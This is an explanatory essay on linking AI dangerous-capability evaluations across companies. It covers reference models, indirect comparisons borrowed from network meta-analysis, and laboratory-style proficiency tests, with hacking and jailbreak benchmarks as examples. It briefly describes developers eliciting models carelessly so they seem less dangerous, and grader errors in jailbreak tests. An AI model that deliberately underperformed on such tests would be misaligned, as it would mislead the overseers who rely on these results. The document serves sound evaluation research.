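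Models work better than people as "common persons", the test-takers who answer every test so that the results can be linked, because every model can answer every question, which is rarely feasible with people. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* split each of five benchmarks into subsets of at least 100 questions, estimated question difficulties separately within each subset, and used the models to put the subsets on one scale with the mean-sigma method. For HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, 3,467 models linked 50 subsets containing 5,600 questions in total.

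Linking the results was easier in that study than it would be for two AI companies. Its subsets came from the same public benchmark, so they probably measured much the same thing, and it had thousands of models to link them. A and B would have perhaps a handful of reference models, and suites written for different threats.

### What can go wrong with the reference

The reference model has to be the same at both companies, including its weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* points out that giving the same people both tests controls for stable differences in ability, but not for changes in ability between sittings. A frozen model can't learn between test runs, but a company that hosts a model can alter it between them.

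Both companies also have to elicit the reference's abilities equally well. Suppose B tunes its software for its own model, and the poor fit lowers the reference's score by half a logit. With proper elicitation, the reference would have solved about 29 of B's tasks instead of 20. B's model would then be only 0.69 logits ahead of the reference, and A's model would lead B's by 0.13 logits.

Neglect is probably the most common reason for poor elicitation of a reference model, since a developer gains little by spending weeks improving another company's model. A developer that wants to advertise its progress also has a motive to make the reference look weak. But one that wants its new model to seem no more dangerous than existing models has a motive to elicit the reference thoroughly and its own model carelessly. An institute could reduce poor elicitation of the reference by requiring each developer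 to reproduce the reference's known score on a public benchmark before running it on private tasks. That wouldn't show whether the developer had tried hard enough with its own model.

The reference model must have no earlier connection to one of the suites that would skew its score. For example, its training data might include some of A's tasks, or B might have chosen tasks because the reference failed them. A similar problem arose in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) reports that human testers had found some of its prompts by attacking particular models, and that those prompts were then replayed on others. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 slightly outperformed OpenAI's o3 on this test, which OpenAI says it expected because the prompts targeted its own models. The Claude models might have had other weaknesses that nobody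 had looked for.

A reference model is almost useless for linking if it scores near 0 or 100 per cent. In the same exchange, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 1.000 on a test of whether they would reveal a password, so their scores can't be used to measure how easy that test was. Similarly, Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate of anything up to about 7 per cent. The strongest models succeeded on about half the tasks, so they are probably at least 2.5 logits ahead of Kimi K3 on this outcome, but they could be much further ahead.

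### Why one reference model is too few

A single reference can show that one suite is harder than another, but not whether a logit represents the same difference in ability on both. Suppose A and B add a weaker and a stronger reference model:

| | A's suite | B's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker reference | 30% | 10% |
| Original reference | 40% | 20% |
| Stronger reference | 50% | 36% |

The three models span 0.85 logits on A's suite and 1.62 on B's, so B's suite seems to magnify differences between models by a factor of about 1.9. This could happen if A's suite mixes very easy and very hard tasks, like the mixed suite described at the start. The lead of 1.19 logits on B's suite then corresponds to only about 0.62 on A's, which puts A's model about 0.2 logits ahead instead of 0.38 behind.

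Three models don't settle the matter either. With 100 tasks per suite, chance alone would produce a difference in spacing this large about one time in nine. Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests*, a guide from a statistical software maker, recommends using at least five people who take both tests and are spread across the range of ability. The analyst plots their abilities on one test against those on the other. If the slope of the line is close to 1, adding a constant is enough to convert between the scales. Otherwise, the conversion must change both the zero and the unit, as it does between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Burga León (2008), in *Common-Item (or Common Person) Equating with Different Test Discriminations*, expects tests from different publishers to need the second kind of conversion, and suites from different AI companies probably need it too.

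Reference models also have their own strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a typical model does half a logit better or worse on B's suite than its result on A's suite would suggest. A link based on one reference would typically be wrong by half a logit, and nobody could detect the error. With five unrelated references, the typical error would fall to about 0.22 logits. Five models from one family would help less because they tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

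Running several reference models can also reveal that two suites measure different things. Yu and Osborn Popp (2005), in *Test Equating by Common Items and Common Subjects*, describe a check that shifts one set of ability estimates so that the averages match, then counts the people whose results differ by more than measurement error would allow. In their example, 30 people took two computer skills exams and three fell outside the 95 per cent band, which chance would produce about one time in five. They concluded that the exams seemed to measure the same construct. In another example, people's estimated abilities stayed much the same across three practice exams but changed on the real one, which suggested that the real exam measured something else.

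Winsteps guidance suggests considering whether to drop people whose results are far from the line. That is reasonable for a single outlying reference model. But if several reference models rank in a different order on A's suite than on B's, dropping them would remove the best evidence that the suites shouldn't be on one scale.

### Open-weight or hosted references

Open-weight models have two advantages as references. Nobody can alter or withdraw a copy that a company has already downloaded, and each company can run its copy on its own machines without revealing its tasks. If the reference were a rival's hosted model, A would have to send its secret tasks through the rival's computers, unless the companies used a secure enclave like those described earlier.

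The main drawback is that open-weight models may be too weak. UK AISI and CAISI describe GLM-5.2 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026, but in their simulated network attack it got less than half as far as the best American models. A link based on GLM-5.2 and weaker models would have to extrapolate to the frontier, where the hazard results matter most.

Hosted models are stronger, but their safeguards can distort the results. UK AISI and CAISI had the safeguards on American models disabled for their tests. A competitor whose reference is a public version, with safeguards enabled, might therefore record refusals as inability. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some external safeguards for each other, but the Claude models still declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in OpenAI's tests of hallucination (making things up).

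Graders may also be less accurate for some model families than for others. In a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards), OpenAI's automated grader made mistakes about every model, but more often about Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that grader errors caused most of the apparent gap between those models and its own o3 and o4-mini. Comparing models with a reference model doesn't remove an error that affects the reference model more than the others.

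A mix of reference models seems best. Several open-weight models could cover the lower and middle parts of the scale, and an institute could hold frozen copies of one or two retired frontier models to cover the top. Companies would have to trust the institute with the weights, and the institute would need a secure way to run the models on private tasks.

### References grow old

Even a good reference model soon falls behind newer models. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench a month after GLM-5.2's release. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the frontier was advancing each year by about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

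As developers write harder tasks to keep up with newer models, the scores of old reference models fall towards zero. If B replaced its suite with one that was two logits harder, the original reference model would solve about 3 tasks out of 100 instead of 20, and the standard error of its score would rise from 0.25 logits to about 0.56.

Changes in what models are good at may also weaken a link. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* estimated the difficulty of science questions from 2,998 models released before May 2024, then used short adaptive tests to estimate the abilities of 322 later models. The average error was between a third and a half larger than for a random selection of models. Leaving out a family of 321 models with a different architecture had much less effect. This suggests that age may be a bigger problem than architecture, although the study left out only one family.

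Developers can introduce new references by running them alongside the old ones for a while, as laboratories do when they replace a certified material. Without that overlap, the standard shifts. AILuminate's reference combines the two best-scoring systems among those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, using the worse of their scores. MLCommons expects this reference to improve over time. A system with 3 per cent violating responses would earn "good" against a reference at 3 per cent, but only "fair" once the reference reached 1.5 per cent. This is a sensible way to raise expectations, but grades from different years aren't comparable.

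The choice of reference matters even within a single year. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the benchmark, used three open models as candidate references to reduce the bias from choosing just one.

### How o1 compared with its references

Governments have already run rival companies' models on the same private tasks. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as CAISI and the British institute were then called, reported tests comparing OpenAI's o1 with date-stamped versions of four earlier models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The British tests used 47 hacking tasks, 32 of them private, and the American tests used Cybench, a public set of 40. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

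| | o1 | Best reference | o1's lead in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 45% | 35% | 0.42 |
| British tasks, technical non-expert level | 79% | 90% | −0.87 |
| British tasks, cybersecurity apprentice level | 46% | 46% | 0 |

o1 was ahead of the best reference model on one of these task sets, behind on another and level on the third. If the sets measured one ability in the same unit, o1's lead over a given reference would be about the same on each, apart from chance. Chance could explain much of the variation, since the lead on Cybench is only four tasks. The best reference may also have been a different model each time, and choosing the highest of several scores favours whichever model was lucky. Linking the sets properly would require every reference model's score on every set.

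The institutes warned that the results couldn't reliably compare the models' capabilities. Their software might suit some models better than others, and they had to adapt it because the early version of o1 had trouble using tools. If two government institutes working together couldn't rule out unequal elicitation, competing companies will find it even harder.

### Using references to mark a threshold

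Reference models may be more useful for judging whether a model crosses a danger threshold than for measuring the gap between two models. Suppose a study with human participants finds that one reference gives novices no meaningful help with a dangerous task, and that a stronger reference clearly does. Each company could run both on its private suite and report whether its new model falls below the first, above the second or in between. A regulator could then treat any model that might be above the second reference as needing stronger safeguards, without knowing the exact gap between A's model and B's.

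The suites would still have to measure the skill that made the stronger reference helpful. A model could score below that reference on short questions but be better at guiding someone through laboratory work. For models that score between the two references, the regulator would need another human study or a more cautious rule.

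## What can be learned from comparing medical treatments never tested together?

Doctors often have to choose between two drugs that nobody has tested against each other, because each manufacturer compared its own drug only with a placebo. Medical statisticians have a standard way of comparing such drugs, and they have checked how often it gives the wrong answer. Two AI developers that run the same reference model on different task sets face the same problem, with the reference model serving as the placebo.

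### Subtracting the placebo

Suppose that in one trial, 60 per cent of patients recover on drug A and 40 per cent on the placebo. In another trial, 45 per cent recover on drug B and 20 per cent on the placebo. These are the same figures as in the reference model example, with patients instead of tasks.

It is tempting to ignore the placebo groups and compare 60 with 45. *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis* (1997) warns that this is no better than comparing results from studies without randomisation, since B's patients may simply have been sicker. The paper proposes comparing the drugs' effects instead, and statisticians call this the Bucher method after its first author:

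effect of B relative to A = effect of B relative to placebo − effect of A relative to placebo

In logits, this is 1.19 − 0.81, or 0.38 in B's favour. The fact that B's patients were sicker doesn't bias the comparison, as long as being sicker lowered recovery on the drug and on the placebo by the same number of logits.

The choice of scale can change which treatment looks better. With drug A, the share of patients who fail to recover falls from 60 to 40 per cent. With drug B, it falls from 80 to 55 per cent. Drug A is slightly better by relative reduction (33 per cent against 31), but drug B is better by percentage points (25 against 20). Phillippo, Ades and colleagues (2016) warn in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 18* that conclusions can reverse in this way when the trials' underlying success rates differ widely. For AI models, the formulas of item response theory are a reason to prefer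 logits, but developers should still agree on the scale before they see the results.

### Why the errors add up

Subtracting one effect from the other gives an indirect estimate whose variance is the sum of the two effects' variances, as *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis* explains.

With 100 tasks per suite, squaring the standard error formula used for the anchor tasks gives a variance of 0.083 for A's model's lead over the reference and 0.103 for B's. These add up to 0.186, so the 0.38-logit gap between the two leads has a standard error of about 0.43. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.47 to 1.22, so either model could rank higher. If the scores stayed the same, each suite would need about 510 tasks for the interval to exclude zero.

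If all the trials are about equally informative, an indirect comparison needs about four times as many as a direct one to be equally precise, according to *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons*. Each drug's comparison with the placebo gets half the data, which doubles its variance, and adding the two variances doubles it again. If the companies in the AI example used all 400 attempts to run both of their own models on the same 200 tasks, the standard error would be about 0.20.

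This arithmetic assumes that the errors in all four scores are independent, which is unlikely. Pairing results by task can make each lead more precise, as it did with the anchor tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting such paired differences.

Other kinds of dependence, such as repeated attempts at one task, make the true error larger. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for analysing AI tests, reports that allowing for repeated attempts can more than triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical testing software gives standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the 0.43 here were too small by that much, the correct figure would be between 0.72 and 1.08.

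### From one path to a network

Network meta-analysis extends the Bucher method to any number of treatments and combines direct and indirect evidence. Seven treatments form 21 possible pairs, but the effects of six treatments relative to the seventh determine all 21 differences. The analysis estimates those six effects from all the trials at once and gives more weight to more precise results. It can use published totals, so AI developers could apply it without releasing results for each task.

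Suppose an institute runs both companies' models on 100 tasks of its own, and A's model solves 55 while B's solves 50. This direct evidence puts A's model ahead by 0.20 logits, with a standard error of 0.28. The indirect evidence puts B's model ahead by 0.38, with a standard error of 0.43. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives the direct one about 70 per cent of the total. The combined estimate puts A's model ahead by 0.03 logits, with a standard error of 0.24.

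### When the paths can be trusted

The combined figure makes sense only if both estimates measure the same difference in treatment effect. This requires transitivity, which means that the sets of trials don't differ systematically in anything that alters the treatments' effects. According to *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis*, trials may differ in things that affect only how patients would do regardless of treatment, but not in things that affect their response to it.

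In AI testing, one suite can be harder overall than another without biasing the comparison, but a different mix of skills can bias it. Suppose A's model is 1.2 logits ahead of the reference at writing exploits and 0.4 ahead at moving unnoticed through a network. A's suite has equal numbers of both kinds of task, so the model's overall lead there is about 0.8. If four-fifths of B's tasks are network tasks, A's model would be about 0.56 ahead of the reference on B's suite (0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.4). B's model would then lead A's by 0.63 logits on that suite instead of 0.38.

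Consistency means that direct and indirect evidence agree, and researchers can test it by node-splitting. The analyst picks one pair of treatments and estimates the difference between them twice, once using only the trials that compared the pair directly and once using the rest of the network (van Valkenhoef, Dias and colleagues, 2015, *Automated generation of node‐splitting models for assessment of inconsistency in network meta‐analysis*).

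In the example with the institute, the two estimates differ by 0.58 logits, with a standard error of 0.52, so chance could easily explain the disagreement. But the difference would have to be about one logit to be statistically significant, so passing the test is weak evidence that the suites agree.

Failing the consistency test wouldn't show which suite was the odd one out. *A Path‐Based Approach for Detecting and Assessing Inconsistency in Network Meta‐Analysis* notes that the discrepancy around a loop of three treatments is the same whichever comparison the analyst treats as the direct one. If the institute hadn't tested both models, there would be no loop to test. *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison* advises a particularly thorough check of how similar the trials are in such cases.

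### How often do direct and indirect results disagree?

The paper that introduced the Bucher method also showed how far its estimates could differ from those of direct comparisons. Its example compared two treatments for preventing a type of pneumonia in people with HIV. The indirect comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.37 in favour of one treatment, whereas trials that compared the two directly gave a risk ratio of 0.64, a much smaller advantage. The gap may be partly due to the different measures, since odds ratios lie further from 1 than risk ratios, and it could also be due to chance (p = 0.11).

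Song, Xiong and colleagues (2011), in *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions*, collected 112 cases in which two treatments could be compared both directly and through a third. The cases covered 1,552 trials and 478,775 patients. The two methods disagreed significantly in 16 cases, or 14 per cent, where chance would produce 5 per cent. Disagreement was more common when there were few trials and when the outcome was subjective. AI tests that rely on a grader's opinion may have the same weakness.

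The direct trials found a significant difference between the treatments in 39 cases. The indirect comparison reached the same conclusion in only 13 of these, probably because it is less precise. In one case, it significantly favoured the other treatment. However, indirect comparisons showed no clear tendency to favour either newer or older treatments.

In *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics*, Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021) also found significant inconsistency in 14 per cent of 201 larger networks. They estimate that between 12 and 20 per cent of networks are truly inconsistent, because the tests miss many real inconsistencies and raise some false alarms.

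That is a fairly good record, but AI developers shouldn't expect to match it. Medical reviewers usually combine trials they already consider similar, whereas developers write task sets for different threat models. It is also hard to predict where the method will fail. Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013), in *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate*, found that overall ratings of the trials' similarity didn't predict the discrepancies well enough.

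The closest evidence about AI comes from tests in which one language model judges which of two other models gave the better answer. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ranked 20 models by how often each beat a single reference model, and repeated the ranking with each of the 20 as the reference. Only 20 per cent of the models kept the same rank throughout.

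The underlying discrepancies were often small, though, and small errors can change many ranks when models are closely matched. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have done the same. It won 72 per cent of the time, a difference of 0.19 logits.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 models by comparing each with a single reference, then checked these rankings against one based on every direct comparison. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 depending on the reference, so about 2 to 9 per cent of pairs were in a different order. In both studies all the models answered the same questions. Indirect comparisons between separate suites would probably be less accurate, because the tasks would differ too.

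### Anchored and unanchored comparisons

NICE, which assesses whether treatments are worth paying for in Britain's health service, often receives indirect comparisons from drug companies. A company typically has data on each patient in its own trial but only published averages from its competitor's. AI developers are in much the same position, since each has its own results for every task but at most a summary of its rival's.

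Phillippo and colleagues' guidance for NICE covers methods that use the detailed data to adjust for differences between trials. If the competitor's patients were older, for instance, the company can give more weight to its own older patients. Developer A could give each of its network tasks a weight of 1.6 and each exploit task a weight of 0.4, to match the mix in B's suite. This would give the corrected lead of 0.56 logits over the reference. But because the weights are uneven, A's 100 tasks would provide only about as much information as 74 equally weighted ones.

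The adjusted result also applies only to B's mix of tasks, which may not resemble what attackers do. Phillippo and colleagues raise the same objection to drug comparisons, because the patients the health service treats may differ from those in either trial.

The guidance distinguishes anchored from unanchored comparisons. An anchored comparison relates two treatments through a comparator that both trials included, such as the same placebo. (The anchor here is a treatment or a model, not an anchor task.) The analyst needs to adjust only for differences that change the treatments' effects relative to that comparator. An unanchored comparison has no common comparator, so the analyst must predict how one trial's patients would have done in the other. That requires knowing and adjusting for every relevant difference, including everything that affects recovery regardless of treatment.

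Phillippo and colleagues note that experts largely consider this impossible, and recommend unanchored comparisons only when no common comparator connects the trials. They quote the statistician David Hoaglin, who wrote that the results "are not worthy of consideration" without evidence that the adjustment makes up for the missing comparator.

Comparing results from developers A and B using documentation alone is an unanchored comparison. Readers would have to predict from the descriptions how A's model would have done on B's tasks, so they would need to know everything that makes those tasks hard. With better documentation, they can adjust for more of the difference, but they can't tell from the scores how much remains, because any constant shift in B's results would fit the scores equally well. In an anchored comparison, the documentation only needs to cover what would change one model's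 lead over another, such as the mix of skills or a tool that suits one model better.

Drug companies make unanchored comparisons when they have no better evidence. *Population adjustment methods for indirect comparisons* reviewed 268 NICE appraisals from 2010 to April 2018 and found that 18 used population adjustment, 16 of them without a common comparator. Most involved cancer drugs, which companies often test without a control group. AI developers have less excuse for such comparisons because running an open-weight reference model is much easier than recruiting patients to take a placebo.

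If developers submit unanchored comparisons, a regulator could follow the NICE guidance and require an estimate of the remaining error. An institute could produce this estimate by predicting models' scores on public benchmarks from the documentation alone and checking them against the real scores.

### What would randomising the tasks achieve?

The analogy with medicine is weakest on randomisation. A drug trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or the placebo, so the two groups differ only by chance. Developers don't need this step because both models can attempt every task in a suite. However, tasks aren't assigned to suites at random, just as patients aren't assigned to trials at random, so transitivity is a concern in both fields. Drug companies recruit from patients who already exist, whereas AI developers write their own tasks and may change them after seeing how their models perform,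 so their suites could differ more than trials do.

Medical researchers also have more trials to work with. The networks that Veroniki and colleagues studied had a median of 20 trials, which helps to show how much a treatment's effect varies from trial to trial. With only one suite per company, nobody can estimate how much a model's lead over the reference varies from suite to suite. If leads typically varied by half a logit between suites, the standard error of the gap between A's and B's models would be 0.83 instead of 0.43, and adding tasks to each suite could never bring it below 0.71.

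An institute could avoid this problem by collecting a common pool of tasks and giving each company 100 of them at random. The two suites would then have the same difficulty and mix of skills, apart from chance differences, so transitivity would hold by design and even the raw scores would be comparable. If A's model solved 60 tasks and B's solved 45, the gap of 0.61 logits (interval 0.04 to 1.17) would be a fair estimate of how far A's model was ahead on tasks like those in the pool, provided both companies elicited their models' abilities equally well.

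A reference model would still be a useful check. If it solved 40 of A's tasks and 20 of B's, as in the earlier example, the institute should be suspicious, because a random split would produce a difference that large only about one time in 400. B's testing software might have caused the difference, or one company might have tampered with its tasks.

Running both models on the same tasks would be more precise, but splitting the pool is safer because each secret task goes to only one company. Splitting is also more practical than randomly assigning models to suites, since tasks are easier to obtain than models. The companies could still contribute tasks to the pool and keep their private suites for other purposes.

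Random allocation wouldn't ensure that the pool represents what attackers do. But some evidence suggests that rankings can stay much the same even when tasks are poorly chosen. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) found that the ranking of algorithms on randomly generated medical tasks largely carried over to clinically meaningful ones, and even to a second dataset. The researchers call the cross-dataset result preliminary and say that clinically meaningful tasks are still essential for decisions about using a particular system. A regulator judging whether a model had crossed a danger threshold would likewise need realistic attacks in the pool.

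## How do measurement laboratories keep their results comparable?

Even if an institute gave companies A and B random tasks from one pool, the comparison would depend on both companies testing competently. Hospital and chemical laboratories check their competence by measuring identical samples and comparing the results. They also tie their results to a shared reference, so that figures from different methods are comparable. AI institutes have run joint exercises that resemble the competence check.

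### Competence and traceability

ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurements, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory measures the same sample again, soon afterwards, with the same method, staff and equipment. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories apply the same method to identical samples. The variances add up:

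reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose repeat measurements within a laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 unit, and laboratories differ from each other with a standard deviation of 2. Single results from different laboratories then have a standard deviation of about 2.2 (√5). Averaging 100 repeats in every laboratory lowers this only to about 2.0. Similarly, an AI developer that repeatedly runs its model on the same tasks reduces only the variation between its own runs.

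A measurement result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of comparisons connects it to a reference, with a known uncertainty at every step. For example, a weight measured on a shop's scales traces back through an inspector's weights to a national standard. Two shops whose chains end at the same standard can compare weights without weighing the same object.

A laboratory can be competent without producing traceable results. If its scales always read 5 per cent too high, its staff may follow the method perfectly and get the same wrong answer every time.

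### A proficiency test, step by step

Laboratories check competence through proficiency tests. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics. The organiser prepares a batch of material, checks that it is uniform, and sends identical samples to every laboratory without revealing the answer. Each laboratory measures its sample with its usual method and reports the result. The organiser then sets an assigned value, which is the best available estimate of the right answer, and gives each laboratory a score:

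z = (result − assigned value) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemists, describes a convention for interpreting the scores. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, a score more than 2 away from zero is a warning, and a score 3 or more away from zero requires action.

AI institutes have produced results that suit a worked example. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores. The institutes didn't calculate z-scores, but suppose an organiser had set the assigned value at 96 per cent and the standard deviation at 2 percentage points:

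| Institute | Score | z |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4% | 0.2 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | −0.6 |
| Singapore, first result | 89.9% | −3.05 |
| Singapore, after corrections | 96.2% | 0.1 |

Singapore's first result would have required action. With a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 2, its score would have been −2.03, only just a warning, so the choice of standard deviation matters a good deal. ISO (2022) gives organisers five ways to set it. They can ask experts, draw on earlier rounds, use a general model, take figures from an earlier study of the method's repeatability and reproducibility, or calculate it from the current round.

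Calculating the standard deviation for scoring from the current round works badly with few participants, because an outlier inflates it and becomes harder to detect. The three institutes' first results average 93.7 with a standard deviation of 3.4, which would give Singapore an unremarkable score of −1.1. With n participants, no score calculated this way can exceed (n − 1)/√n in size. That limit is 1.15 for three institutes and 2.85 for the International Network's ten members, so no member could reach 3. Using the median and an outlier-resistant measure of spread would help, but it would be safer to decide in advance how much error is acceptable when comparing models.

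Participants can also cheat. Thompson et al. (2006) devote a section of their protocol for chemical laboratories to collusion and falsified results. Even without cheating, AI testers might take more care than usual because they know someone is checking.

### What the institutes' joint exercises found

In the 2024 pilot, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes even used the same eight examples. The institutes compared their code and logs, and traced the gaps to limits on the length of the model's output and to differences in how their software picked out the final answer. Before the corrections, the same model looked 1.10 logits weaker in Singapore than in the United States, nearly twice the 0.61-logit gap between A's and B's models. (Near 100 per cent, small differences in percentage points are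 large in logits.)

On SQuAD2.0, a test of reading comprehension, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American institute optimised its instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7. The other two institutes used basic instructions. The model scored 77.5 in Singapore, where the prompt included four examples, and 73.3 in Britain, where it included none. The American and British scores had standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4, which give a standard error of 0.5 for the difference between them. The scores differed by 9.4 points, almost 19 times that amount, so the published margins of error evidently didn't cover the choice of prompt.

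The second exercise, in early 2025, tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different hosting. Repeated runs in English and Japanese were consistent enough that the institutes relied on a single run per language.

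Grading was less consistent. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, human annotators judged 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, while an automated grader flagged only 41. For the second model, the figures were 30 and 11. Switching from the automated grader to the human annotators would raise the log-odds of an unacceptable answer by 0.80 for the first model and 1.05 for the second. People also disagreed with each other. The French and English annotators saw similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. In Korea, four reviewers disagreed on several answers, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

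The Japanese annotators could also see which model had written an answer and how the automated grader had rated it. The Japanese institute suggested hiding this information in future, much as the organiser of a proficiency test hides the assigned value. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) called for more detailed grading rubrics. It also found that agreeing on prompts beforehand, as the institutes had done for the cyber tests, saved time reviewing the results.

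The third exercise tested agents. For its cyber tests, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the shared baseline as ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the same tools, and a temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output) of 0.7. Each institute then changed particular settings and kept the rest constant, so the exercise measured the effects of settings more than the differences between institutes.

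Most settings made little difference. Higher temperatures significantly reduced one model's success, but different prompts and the removal of single tools had no significant effect. The choice of benchmark mattered most. In the runs that compared prompts, which used a temperature of 1.0, the baseline results were:

| | Cybench | Intercode | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 10.5% | 67.5% | 2.87 |
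| Model F | 8.2% | 56.5% | 2.68 |

Changing the prompt shifted results by at most about 0.24 logits, less than a tenth of the difference between the benchmarks. These models were fairly weak at hacking, and prompts or tools might matter more for stronger ones. Still, the results suggest that even if institutes remove much of the variation due to procedure, a much larger difference due to the tasks can remain.

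Grading remained a problem in the other half of the exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one automated grader disagreed with human annotators on about 23 per cent of agents' runs, and another on about 28 per cent. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the two institutes' follow-up on whether agents leak data during ordinary work.

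### What a proficiency test would add for companies A and B

Suppose A and B both took a proficiency test with the same frozen model and tasks, and both scored close to zero. This would be good evidence that neither company's software or graders had distorted its results on those tasks. It wouldn't show whether A's private suite is harder than B's, because neither suite was part of the test.

The test would also show how much error to allow for differences between testers. The standard deviation of the three institutes' results on GSM8K was 0.56 logits at first and 0.21 after corrections. If A and B differed as much as the institutes did at first, the standard error of the 0.61-logit gap between their models would rise from 0.29 to 0.84, even if their suites were equally hard. If they differed only as much as the institutes did after corrections, it would rise to 0.41. Both estimates are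 weak because they rest on three institutes and one mathematics test, but they suggest that joint debugging is worthwhile.

Passing wouldn't show that a company had tried hard enough with its own new model, but an institute could check this by occasionally rerunning part of the company's ordinary tests.

### How a blood test became comparable

HbA1c is haemoglobin with glucose attached. Haemoglobin is a protein in red blood cells, and the share of it that is HbA1c reflects a person's average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. In 1993 an American trial, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, showed that intensive treatment to lower blood sugar reduced damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. But doctors couldn't safely apply the trial's HbA1c figures to their own patients, because results from different laboratories weren't comparable.

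Results differed partly because laboratories reported different quantities, such as HbA1c, the broader group HbA1, or all haemoglobin with glucose attached. According to *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization*, only half the laboratories surveyed in 1993 reported HbA1c or its equivalent. *Interlaboratory comparison of glycohemoglobin results*, which covers surveys from before standardisation, describes very large variation within and between types of method.

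The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP) made the trial's method the reference and linked ordinary laboratories to it in stages. A small network of reference laboratories keeps its methods calibrated to the trial's. For a 2021 survey by the College of American Pathologists, nine of these laboratories each measured every blood sample three times on each of two days, and the average for each sample became its target value. Manufacturers compare their methods with a reference laboratory's on 40 blood samples. For certification, at least 36 of the 40 results must be within 5 per cent of the reference laboratory's, according to a talk published by the test maker QuidelOrtho.

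By the end of 2002, 98 per cent of the roughly 2,000 laboratories surveyed reported HbA1c or its equivalent. For most certified methods, the coefficient of variation between laboratories (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average) was below 5 per cent. The NGSP reports that the coefficient was 2.4 to 2.8 per cent across all methods in a 2023 survey. For blood with an HbA1c of 7.0 per cent, that is a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.20 percentage points.

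A 2007 change in grading shows the difference between competence and traceability. MLO's *A heightened awareness* reports that the College stopped grading laboratories on their agreement with their peers and began grading them against the NGSP's reference values. Under the old system, laboratories using a biased method could all pass if they shared the same bias. AI developers would have the same problem if an auditor checked only that a company's staff could reproduce one another's results on its own suite.

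The College also lowered its permitted error from 15 per cent to 7 per cent by 2011, according to Westgard QC's *Quality Requirements and Standards*, and the limit was 6 per cent in 2022. Suppose a patient's true HbA1c is 7.0 per cent, which is above the 6.5 per cent threshold for diagnosing diabetes. Under the 15 per cent limit, a laboratory could report 5.95 per cent, which is below the threshold, and still pass. Under the 6 per cent limit, the lowest passing result is 6.58 per cent, which is above the threshold. A regulator with a danger threshold could similarly set the permitted error for AI testers by working out how large an error would change its decision.

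Standards can rise too quickly, however. Westgard QC found that in 2011, results from 66 per cent of 3,026 laboratories varied so much that even a laboratory with no bias would miss the 7 per cent limit on roughly one sample in 20 or more. The NGSP certifies a method at the manufacturer's site, with one instrument and one batch of chemicals under optimal conditions, and results from ordinary laboratories vary more. Test software tuned by an AI company's own engineers may likewise perform worse when others use it.

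A later international reference method measures HbA1c more specifically, and gives about 5.3 per cent for blood that would be 7.0 per cent on the NGSP scale. Doctors could keep using the NGSP scale, even though it was not chemically perfect, because it was consistent and the trial had connected it to patients' health. An AI scale could also be based on a convention, but it would need studies connecting its numbers to what attackers can do.

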